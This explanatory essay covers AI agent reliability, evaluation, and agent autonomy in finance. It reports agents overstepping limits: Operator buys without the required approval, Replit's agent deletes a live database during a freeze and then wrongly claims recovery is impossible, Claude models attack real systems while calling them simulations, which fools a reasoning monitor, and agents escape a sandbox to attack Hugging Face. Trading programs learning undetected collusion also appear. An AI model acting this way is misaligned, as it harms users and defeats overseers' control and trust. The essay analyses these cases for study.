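Agents' minor errors and serious failures can have different causes. If a café's agent keeps ordering too many napkins, better stock records may fix the problem, but they won't stop a coding agent from deleting a database. Napkin errors could fall to zero without changing the chance of a deletion. Some small errors do share a cause with large ones. An agent that reads "10 boxes" as "10 items" will make the same mistake with paper cups and insulin, so a minor error with cups could give a hospital a useful warning. To know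 which errors matter, someone has to find out why each one happened, because a count doesn't show the causes.

### What nuclear regulators do instead

Meltdowns are too rare and too serious for nuclear regulators to wait for a large sample, so they study precursors, which are events that completed part of the path to an accident. For each event at an American reactor, analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed, damaging the core. They count the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it was at least one in 1,000. An event that hurts nobody can therefore rank far above one that injures several workers.

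An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977 shows the value of this approach. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence of events at Three Mile Island melted much of the core.

A firm can apply the same reasoning to agents. Suppose a large theft requires an agent to order a payment to a criminal's account, the payment service to let it through and the bank to fail to recover the money. If the probabilities of these steps are 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, multiplying them gives a 1 in 10 million chance of theft per payment. To show that the rate is that low from completed thefts alone, the firm would need 30 million payments without a theft. It can estimate the first probability from far fewer payments, provided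 it records both those its controls blocked and those that went through.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the second is the chance that the payment service misses a case that has already fooled the agent. A convincing fake invoice may fool both. If the service misses half of the cases that fool the agent, instead of 1 in 100, theft is 50 times as likely. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in systems that run several independently written programs as a safeguard. The programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so together they are less reliable than multiplication suggests. Claudius and its chief executive were an even weaker combination because they ran on the same model.

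Precursors are also easier to recognise after an accident than before one. Investigators nearly always find earlier warnings, but similar warnings may have appeared at many sites where nothing went wrong. A firm that logs 5,000 blocked commands a week can't investigate all of them, and most will be harmless. It has to rank them by how much protection was left, which requires knowing in advance how a disaster could happen. That is easier to work out for a reactor than for an agent with a web browser, because engineers have studied reactor designs for decades.

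### What a low-stakes record can establish

A record of minor mistakes is good evidence about common faults. If an agent gets the quantity wrong in 200 of 10,000 purchases, the firm can estimate the error rate at 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. It can look for patterns in the errors, change the instructions and see whether the rate falls. It can also measure how often reviewers notice mistakes and how often a spending limit stops them, which will be useful when the firm considers riskier work. But a disaster that happens once in 100,000 purchases would probably not appear in that record.

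Whether the record is good enough depends on the largest loss the agent can cause. Suppose none of the 10,000 purchases led to a serious failure, and a spending limit caps the loss on any one purchase at $500. The expected loss from serious failures is then at most about 3/10,000 × $500, or $0.15 per purchase, which many firms would accept. If the agent could lose $10 million on a purchase, the same clean record would only limit the expected loss to about $3,000 per purchase.

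That $3,000 is a 95% bound, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a bound as a cautious estimate can make later decisions worse, and recommends using all the available information instead. For an agent that can lose $10 million at once, most of that information will have to come from its design, its limits and the causes of its near misses.

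## Whether behaviour carries over when the setting changes

A failure rate applies only to the setting where it was measured. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified operating conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can yet specify those conditions for AI agents. An agent may encounter websites, tools and instructions that its developers never anticipated. People may also disagree about whether an agent failed if it got the right result by breaking a rule.

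A firm can compare the setting where it tested an agent with the one where it wants to use it. The results are more likely to carry over if the agent has the same model, software and tools in both settings, and if its inputs, its supervision, the incentives of the people it deals with and the number of other agents it works alongside are similar. A change in any of these can change how often things go wrong, even if the model stays the same.

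### How each condition can fail

The same model can perform very differently in different software. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on a test of reproducing scientific results when it ran in Claude Code than in the researchers' original software. Some of the improvement came from correcting grading errors. A bank that connects this model to its own payment software creates a third system, and neither score is a safe guide to how well that system will work.

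Inputs can change without anyone noticing. An agent might process thousands of American invoices without a mistake, then pay €1.25 on a German supplier's bill for "1.250 €", which means 1,250 euros. The agent's ability has not changed, but its earlier invoices never used a period to separate thousands.

Higher stakes also attract people who want to cheat the agent. Suppose an agent can pay invoices of up to $50. Only one invoice in 10,000 is fake, because there is so little to steal, and the agent falls for 20% of the fakes, so it pays one fake in every 50,000 invoices. The firm then raises the limit to $50,000, and fraudsters send more fakes, which now make up one invoice in 100. The agent still falls for 20% of them, so it pays one fake in every 500 invoices, 100 times the earlier rate. The increase could be even larger, since fraudsters will probably put more effort into each fake.

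Supervision can make an unreliable agent look reliable. If an agent gets 10% of refunds wrong and a clerk corrects nearly all of those errors, customers rarely notice. Without the clerk, one customer in ten gets the wrong amount.

Adding more agents can produce behaviour that a test of one agent would miss. Scientific American reported that OpenAI agents got out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found the following month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The number of agents can matter even if they never communicate. One agent that always buys from the cheapest supplier saves its owner money, but 1,000 copies could buy all of that supplier's stock in a morning.

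### The same tasks in less helpful surroundings

Most tests place agents in surroundings that contain little beyond what the task needs. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added everyday problems to 618 tasks, such as changing a password, in a simulated set of nine apps. In one version, someone other than the user asked for a change, such as a friend who emailed a different password. In another, a record contained instructions to do something unrelated. A third included a request to change something in an app outside the task, and in a fourth, an error left it unclear whether an action had gone through. The final version combined all the problems that suited the task. The user's instruction and the correct result were the same in every version.

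| Model | Success without added problems | Success with all problems | Share of success rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 56.0% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 72.5% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 27.5% | 30% |
| Average of 16 models | 69.5% | 31.3% | 45% |

The three named models scored about equally well on the ordinary tasks, so a firm could not have predicted from those scores which would handle the problems best.

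Requests from someone other than the user did the most damage, on their own reducing the models' successes by an average of 42%. Agents were no more careful when the stakes were higher, at least in a simulation where the money was imaginary. They acted on these requests about as often when they involved money or passwords as when they changed something reversible. A human assistant might let the boss's friend move a lunch booking, but would normally check before letting the same friend redirect a payment.

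Lia and Dipta emphasise that the strongest models lost the most, which is true in percentage points. Success rates fell by 47 points for the five best models and by 25 for the five weakest. But the best models started from a higher rate and kept about half of it, compared with 44% for the weakest, and they still completed more than twice as many tasks. A stronger model is therefore usually still the better choice, even though its score in a clean test is further from what it will achieve in messier conditions.

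The size of these losses depends heavily on how the researchers designed the problems. Planted instructions reduced successes by 4% when they were in an email and by 24% when they were in a text message. The three models named in the table also attempted each task only once. The experiment is good evidence that a high score can depend on helpful surroundings, but a firm can't use it to calculate how often its own agent will fail.

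### What the reliability study measured

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, even when nothing changes. Rabanser and colleagues measured this and other aspects of reliability in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web search, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used its airline tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks because those contained errors.

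Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used another model to judge whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious the errors were. They combined the results into twelve measures.

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
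| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take the actions in the same order and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much success falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
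| Safety | How often the agent follows the rules, and how severe its violations are |

Outcome consistency is the simplest of these to calculate. If an agent completes a task with probability p, its score for that task is:

(2p − 1)²

An agent's outcome consistency on a task is calculated from the variance of its pass-or-fail results, p(1 − p), where p is its success rate. The variance is largest, at 1/4, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. At 80% success the score is 0.6², or 0.36, and at 95% it is 0.9², or 0.81. The agent's overall outcome consistency is the average of its scores across tasks.

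Two agents can both be right 80% of the time and have very different scores. Suppose one always succeeds on eight of ten equally common types of refund and always fails on the other two. It scores 1, and the firm can send the two types it fails on to a person. The other has an 80% chance of success on every refund, so it scores 0.36. The firm has to check all of its refunds because it can't tell in advance which ones the agent will get wrong.

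A high score for outcome consistency is not always good, because an agent that fails every time also scores 1. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent got 17% of tasks right and scored 0.80, while GPT-5.5 got 71% right but scored only 0.71. If a model goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its consistency falls from 1 to 0 even though it has become more useful. Slow progress on this measure therefore comes partly from models beginning to solve harder tasks.

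### How much reliability has improved

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier to achieve on more structured tasks, which would be encouraging for routine work such as processing standard orders.

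The overall score could not have risen as fast as accuracy, because some of its parts started near their maximum. Every agent on the tracker scored at least 0.84 for robustness. Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well, although some did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, their confidence did not become noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail, and for some of the latest models it became worse. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a bank that wants staff to review only the uncertain cases could not use that confidence to pick them out.

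Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on the airline tasks. Most violations were not severe, but the result is a poor sign for letting agents handle money without checks.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and does not include deliberate attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan also had a prior view, since they had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption would be slow where errors are serious. Still, they and their colleagues published definitions of every measure. According to Princeton University, they also corrected their consistency formula, which had given zero to any task with mixed results, and blocked websites where agents had looked up GAIA's answers. The general trend held after these changes.

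### Results for newer models

The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are now out of date, but in tests, later models' results still vary widely between repeated attempts at the same task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), agents attempted each programming task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts for only nine of them. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on only 36 tasks, but on all five attempts for 15. Opus 5.5 is the better choice for someone who can run it several times and test the results, while GPT-6 Astra is better for someone who needs the first attempt to be right.

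Average scores can hide this variation. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most of any model in that test, but its total score was the steadiest because good and bad attempts cancelled out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern on 50 repeated tasks. Results changed between attempts on 18% of tasks for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady, but the average score hardly moved. A manager who sees only a monthly error rate could easily conclude that an agent treats every customer consistently.

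The best evidence of improvement comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested successive models on six benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine, general knowledge and security. They looked only at tasks that a model solved in at least two of five runs. On five of the six benchmarks, newer models solved such tasks in a larger share of their runs.

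That result appears to conflict with the Princeton study, but the two used different standards of success. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the run as a success if any answer was right. In some runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can eventually achieve, but an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account and then sends another to the right one has still lost the first payment. Newer models are more dependable when they can keep trying, but there is less evidence that they are much more dependable on the first attempt.

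### The Replit and Operator failures

Two incidents from 2025 show that an agent can be good at its tasks and still do something its user never allowed. When OpenAI launched Operator, an early agent that used a web browser for its user, it announced record results on two tests of browser use. According to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*, Operator completed 87% of tasks on one of them, WebVoyager, but only 38% on OSWorld, which also involves desktop software.

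In a Washington Post column republished by the NZ Herald, Geoffrey Fowler describes asking OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged it in to his grocery accounts, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards, and walked away from the computer. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, although it had already found some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, as recorded in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that Operator had not done so.

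The other case involved a coding agent from Replit, a software development company. Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, had declared a freeze on all changes while testing the agent. The agent deleted his live database anyway, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and the restoration worked.

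Rabanser and colleagues say both agents had seemed capable in internal assessments. Neither failure came from a lack of skill, since Operator completed the checkout and Replit's agent ran its commands successfully. Both could have scored highly on a benchmark that counts completed tasks, because such benchmarks don't necessarily penalise actions the agent was told to avoid. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning, for example by testing whether an agent still obeys "do not delete the database" when the instruction is reworded. That is plausible, but they argued this after the incidents and did not test either agent.

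The outcomes also depended on what the agents could access and which of their actions people could undo. Without a saved card, Operator could have found expensive eggs but not bought them. Lemkin got his data back because a copy survived. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring recoverability separately for agents that act on outside systems. An agent that scores well on every other measure can still be unsuitable for a job where nobody can reverse its worst mistake.

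### Agents that mistake the real world for a test

Firms often test an agent in a simulation before connecting it to real systems. The test is misleading if the agent behaves differently when it believes its actions have no consequences. Agents can also make the dangerous mistake of treating a real system as a simulation.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models also lacked the security safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

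The models misjudged their situations in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed. An unreleased research model investigated whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. It stopped its attack when it realised that the internet was real, although Anthropic's reruns suggest that this was partly luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack, because the company shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise. Anthropic has not yet examined the fourth incident as closely, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

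Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. Anthropic changed its view after further experiments. It replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more willing to admit that it might cause harm, but continued until the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

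Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Telling an agent that its surroundings are real may therefore not be enough to make it careful. This matters outside security testing, because practice systems often look like live ones. A trading agent may practise with imaginary money on the same screens it later uses to move real money. If it still treats its trades as practice, it could take risks that its owner would not accept.

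An agent's claim that its setting is simulated can also mislead its supervisors. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. A supervisor needs independent evidence of what an agent's actions affect, especially when the agent's explanation sounds reasonable.

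Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted behaviour this serious. None had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. It is hard to know how worrying the 30% is, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

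These incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases of similar severity. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack. That is probably right for most office work, but the search is not conclusive, because an earlier, narrower one missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic has asked METR to investigate the four incidents independently. This kind of harm can also occur when a model is given internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after British government testers deliberately gave it access.

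### Why a trial can overstate later failures

A change of setting can also make an agent safer, because the model will often be better by the time a firm uses it for important work. Operator's egg purchase is weak evidence about browser agents released almost two years later, and Claudius's early losses are weak evidence about the newest models. The fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation happened within a few months, and the Princeton study also found fewer rule violations in newer models.

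Trials can also be harsher than normal use, as when Anthropic's employees tried to trick Claudius. Lia and Dipta deliberately filled their simulated apps with problems. If only one task in ten had contained all of those problems and the rest none, Claude Fable 5.1 would have succeeded about 92.5% of the time instead of 56%. A firm therefore needs to know how often such problems occur in its own work before it can use the results.

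Firms also have more reason to pay for checks when they have more to lose. A tester may let an agent work on a live database because the project is an experiment, while a bank would normally insist on a separate copy. After the deletion, Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically and improved its tools for restoring data. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements for Operator. If these measures work, the same products will fail in the same way less often than the original incidents suggest.

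Other firms do not automatically adopt such precautions. Nine months after the Replit incident, a different coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups. A forecast that assumes better checks should therefore include only those the firm already has or has at least committed to pay for.

Good checks can make a large difference when the setting becomes more hostile. In the earlier invoice example, the agent paid one fake in every 500 invoices after the limit rose to $50,000. Suppose the firm now phones suppliers, using numbers it already has, before making large payments, and this stops 99% of the fakes that fool the agent. The rate falls back to the trial's one in 50,000. If each fake is for the maximum amount, the expected loss is $1 per invoice, compared with $100 without the calls and a tenth of a cent in the trial. The agent is worth using if it still saves the firm $5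 per invoice after the cost of the calls and the firm can survive an occasional $50,000 loss.

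## Finance: fast losses and many agents acting alike

Financial firms have adopted agents quickly, but few let them move money. The best evidence is a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of British financial firms. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents.

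### What British firms let agents do

Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Many reported more than one kind.

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a human makes | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

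The last row represents about two firms. Even if the 105 firms were a random sample, the true share could be from about 0.2% to nearly 7%. The regulators present the results as evidence only about the firms that took part.

The 46% is harder to interpret because one firm's rules might let an agent freeze a customer's card when a payment looks fraudulent, while another's might only let it file a request with the IT department. The survey's figures for particular tasks are more informative. Coding and office work were the most common uses. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, or 34% including firms that planned to. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within the coming year.

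Some of the largest trading firms are just as cautious. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says that JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had similarly said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly (*Agents of change*, 2026).

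### Why another survey reported 93%

A June survey seems to contradict all this. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), 62% of respondents said their organisation used agents, and 93% of those organisations gave the agents some form of autonomy. CIO Dive later repeated the 93% figure without "some form of", which makes it sound as if nearly every financial firm with agents lets them act alone.

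Most of the 93% supervise their agents closely. Among organisations with agents, 55% allowed limited autonomy with active human oversight, 33% let agents act independently in low-risk situations, and 5% let them act independently on critical matters. Much of the 55% would probably have counted as decision support in the British survey. The Alliance also defined agents broadly enough to include simple bots that do one task.

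The two surveys also use different denominators. The Alliance's autonomy figures are shares of the organisations that have agents, while the British figures are shares of all firms that completed the full survey. Multiplying the Alliance's figures by 62% puts them on roughly the same basis.

| Autonomy | Alliance, share of organisations with agents | Alliance, share of all organisations | British survey |
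|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 33% | About 20% | 22% |
| High or broad | 5% | About 3% | 2% |

The apparent conflict between the surveys almost disappears, though some of the agreement may be luck, because they worded their categories differently and asked different people. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Alliance questioned 340 IT and security professionals around the world between January and March, and several of them could work for the same bank. Anjuna, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling agents and benefits if readers worry about autonomy. Even so, the detailed figures give little support to the alarming version of the headline.

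The figures still differ for trading. In the Alliance's survey, 20% of the organisations with agents, or about 12% of all organisations, used them in trading and investment management. The British figure is at most 9%, even including planned use. But the Alliance's category also covers conventional trading algorithms, and an agent can work in investment management without placing an order.

### What forecasters expected for 2026

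In December 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). That forecast was probably too low. Both surveys found a higher share, and the Alliance had finished collecting its answers by March. However, Gartner may have used a stricter definition of an agent, and firms that use agents may be more willing to answer surveys about them.

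Forecasts about how much authority agents would have were less accurate. In the same article, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, expected early products for consumers to arrive "in earnest" in early 2026. By the end of June, Breeden reported that consumers and merchants were still using agents mainly for recommendations, while humans carried out the transactions. The technology for agents to make payments existed. The Alliance reports that Mastercard had opened its agent payment service to all its American cardholders by the end of 2025, and that Visa had completed hundreds of agent-initiated payments. Visa handles hundreds of millions of payments a day, so its agent-initiated payments were a successful test rather than widespread use.

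Eighty-five percent of the Alliance's respondents expect consumers' agents to make payments eventually, but this forecast is hard to score because it has no date. The British firms' plans for the coming year are more useful because firms know what they are building, although projects can run late and a competitor's success can speed them up.

Robo-advisers such as Betterment and Wealthfront have for years traded funds for retail investors, keeping their savings close to a chosen mix without asking before each trade. They follow fixed rules and mostly hold diversified funds, so an error usually does limited damage. Cryptocurrency traders seem to give software more autonomy, judging by the highly autonomous trading in Anthropic's February study, though some of that trading may have been simulated.

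Private investors can hand their accounts to an agent without a risk committee's permission, so agents may control small investors' money before they control a bank's. These investors may also misjudge how well the limits they set protect them. In December 2022, 3Commas, a company whose bots trade through customers' exchange accounts, confirmed that customers' access keys had leaked. Investors often set these keys to allow trades but not withdrawals. A thief with such a key can still take money by making the account buy an obscure coin from the thief at an inflated price.

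### How trading programs spread

American stock markets went from relying heavily on people to relying mostly on computers within a few years, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption wherever errors are serious. According to a 2010 review by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the New York Stock Exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. By then, high-frequency firms, whose programs hold shares for very short periods, accounted for about half or more of American share trading.

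Firms gave these programs full authority over individual orders because waiting for a human to approve each one would have lost the trade to a faster rival. Firms could also check a program easily by testing it on past prices, starting it with small orders and seeing its profit or loss the same day. Those conditions don't apply to loans. A loan may take years to go bad, and the bank gains little by approving it in a millisecond.

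The programs were also narrower than today's agents. A trading algorithm follows rules that its developers wrote or fitted to market data, and it can't take actions outside those rules, such as emailing a supplier or changing a database. Algorithmic trading is a good precedent for how competition can spread automation through a high-stakes field, but a weaker one for how a language model would behave there.

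### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale would take.

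High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell them. Few other buyers were left, so these firms traded the same contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, and the fund company's program responded by selling faster. The program completed the sale in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same company, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

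The price of the futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in them for five seconds, and the price began to recover. By then, many automated firms had stopped trading individual shares because the prices looked wrong. Some orders matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, so a few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

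The cause is still disputed. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel, including some on the day of the crash. But no explanation requires the selling program to have malfunctioned. It sold 9% of the volume, as instructed, and a test on an ordinary day might have found nothing wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

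Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, at about $170,000 a second. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm traces the loss to a routine software update. Knight had written code for a New York Stock Exchange program that started that morning. The code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

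In the days before the launch, a technician copying the new code to the eight servers that sent out orders missed one, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the switch ran the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg was meant to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped it and had not retested Power Peg. The server kept buying and selling, making about four million trades while working on 212 customer orders.

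Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The switch then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight lost about four times its 2011 profit. It survived the week only because investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company, and a rival took it over the following year. People could not have approved each trade at that speed. An automatic limit on how much the firm could buy or sell in total would have capped the loss without anyone having to understand the fault.

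### The curbs that followed

After the flash crash, American regulators and exchanges placed limits around the programs, which kept their authority to trade.

| What went wrong | What regulators or exchanges did |
|---|---|
| Prices of single shares collapsed | Paused trading after a sharp move, and from 2013 also blocked trades outside a moving price range |
| The whole market could fall too fast | Reset the market-wide halts, which now apply at daily falls of 7%, 13% and 20% |
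| Orders matched with placeholder offers | Banned offers far from the market price |
| Brokers could send faulty orders unchecked | Required automatic limits before orders reach an exchange |

The requirement for automatic limits came into force in 2011, a year before Knight's loss. Knight had some controls, but they did not stop the orders, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking the rule. Since 2018, EU rules have also required firms to test their trading algorithms and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. The market-wide halts stopped American share trading four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

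If agents follow the same pattern, firms will give them authority where speed is profitable, an accident will expose a missing safeguard, and regulators will add the safeguard without withdrawing the authority. This worked tolerably in share trading because exchanges could pause trading and the largest loss fell on the firm that made the mistake. It would work less well where nobody can pause the activity after a mistake.

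### When many agents act alike

A market can fail even if every agent in it works well. Suppose ten funds each use an agent that sells heavily on 1% of days. If the agents decide independently, the chance that all ten sell on the same day is:

0.01¹⁰ = 1 in 100 billion billion

If ten agents each sell on 1% of days, independently of one another, all ten are very unlikely to have sold on the same day even once in the age of the universe. But if a single signal drives all ten, they sell together on 1% of days, or two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days.

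Each fund sells on 1% of days in both cases, so the average amount of selling is the same, and a regulator who inspected the funds one at a time would see no difference. The cases differ in whether the market can absorb the selling. If it can absorb three funds selling at once but not four, independent agents will overwhelm it about once in 2,000 years.

The agents don't have to be identical to sell together. Suppose a shared signal causes half of each fund's selling days, and the fund's own reasons cause the rest. All ten funds then sell together on 0.5% of days, which is still more than once a year. This is correlated failure, in which many agents go wrong at once because they share a model, a supplier or a signal.

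Something similar happened in August 2007, when several human-run hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily over the same few days, although the wider market was fairly calm. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suspected that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, which pushed down the price of shares that similar funds held and forced those funds to sell as well. The managers competed and kept their methods secret, but they had learned from much the same data and held many of the same shares.

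Agents from different firms could be even more alike, because a few companies supply most of the leading models. Two banks that give the same model the same news may get the same advice. But the banks' instructions and holdings differ, and models can give different answers to the same question, so the advice may vary. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger in a real market.

*Project Logos* (2026) studies what makes AI agents' investment decisions more or less alike. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched the project in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, where researchers can vary the conditions and compare the agents' choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. BIS also plans to study whether the agents amplify stress and whether changes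 to the market or the agents could prevent this.

The simulation lets central banks watch hundreds of crashes without anyone losing money. Its results will depend on how realistic the other traders are and whether the agents treat imaginary money as they would real money. A finding about one model may no longer hold once firms replace that model. The most useful results will probably be comparisons, such as whether agents from three suppliers herd less than agents from one.

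Firms can also fail together when a shared supplier fails. In the British survey, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the firms' cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost banks an estimated $1.15 billion. No agents were involved, but an update that made agents slightly worse at judging risk could be harder to deal with because the computers would keep working.

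### Trading programs that learn to collude

Trading programs can also coordinate in ways that benefit their owners and harm everyone else. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji, simulated a market in which several programs had private information about an asset's value. The programs learned by trial and error and could not communicate. According to 凤凰网, they kept reacting to one another's trades until the result resembled price manipulation.

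A trader with private information wants to buy before the price rises. But large orders reveal the information and push the price up, so informed traders earn more as a group if they all keep their orders small. Each is still tempted to place larger orders than the rest. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* identifies two ways trading programs could all keep their orders small despite this incentive.

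One is the threat of retaliation. Suppose two programs each earn $10,000 a day when both trade cautiously. If one trades aggressively, it earns $15,000 that day, but the other then does the same, and both earn only $6,000 a day for the next five days. The first program has gained $5,000 and lost $20,000. After enough rounds, it learns to hold back. This works only when prices are steady enough for a program to infer from them that a rival has traded aggressively.

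The other way needs no threat and works in noisier markets. A program that tries an aggressive trade and loses money through bad luck may stop making such trades, even if they would be profitable on average. If all the programs learn in the same flawed way, they all trade too cautiously and earn more as a result.

In the vending simulation described earlier, the models discussed prices by email, so a supervisor could have read the messages. The Wharton programs left no messages, and each owner would have seen only a steady profit. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that trading agents might collude in ways that escape detection, and said that firms' heads of trading would be held responsible. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*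 (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall gave a similar warning this November.

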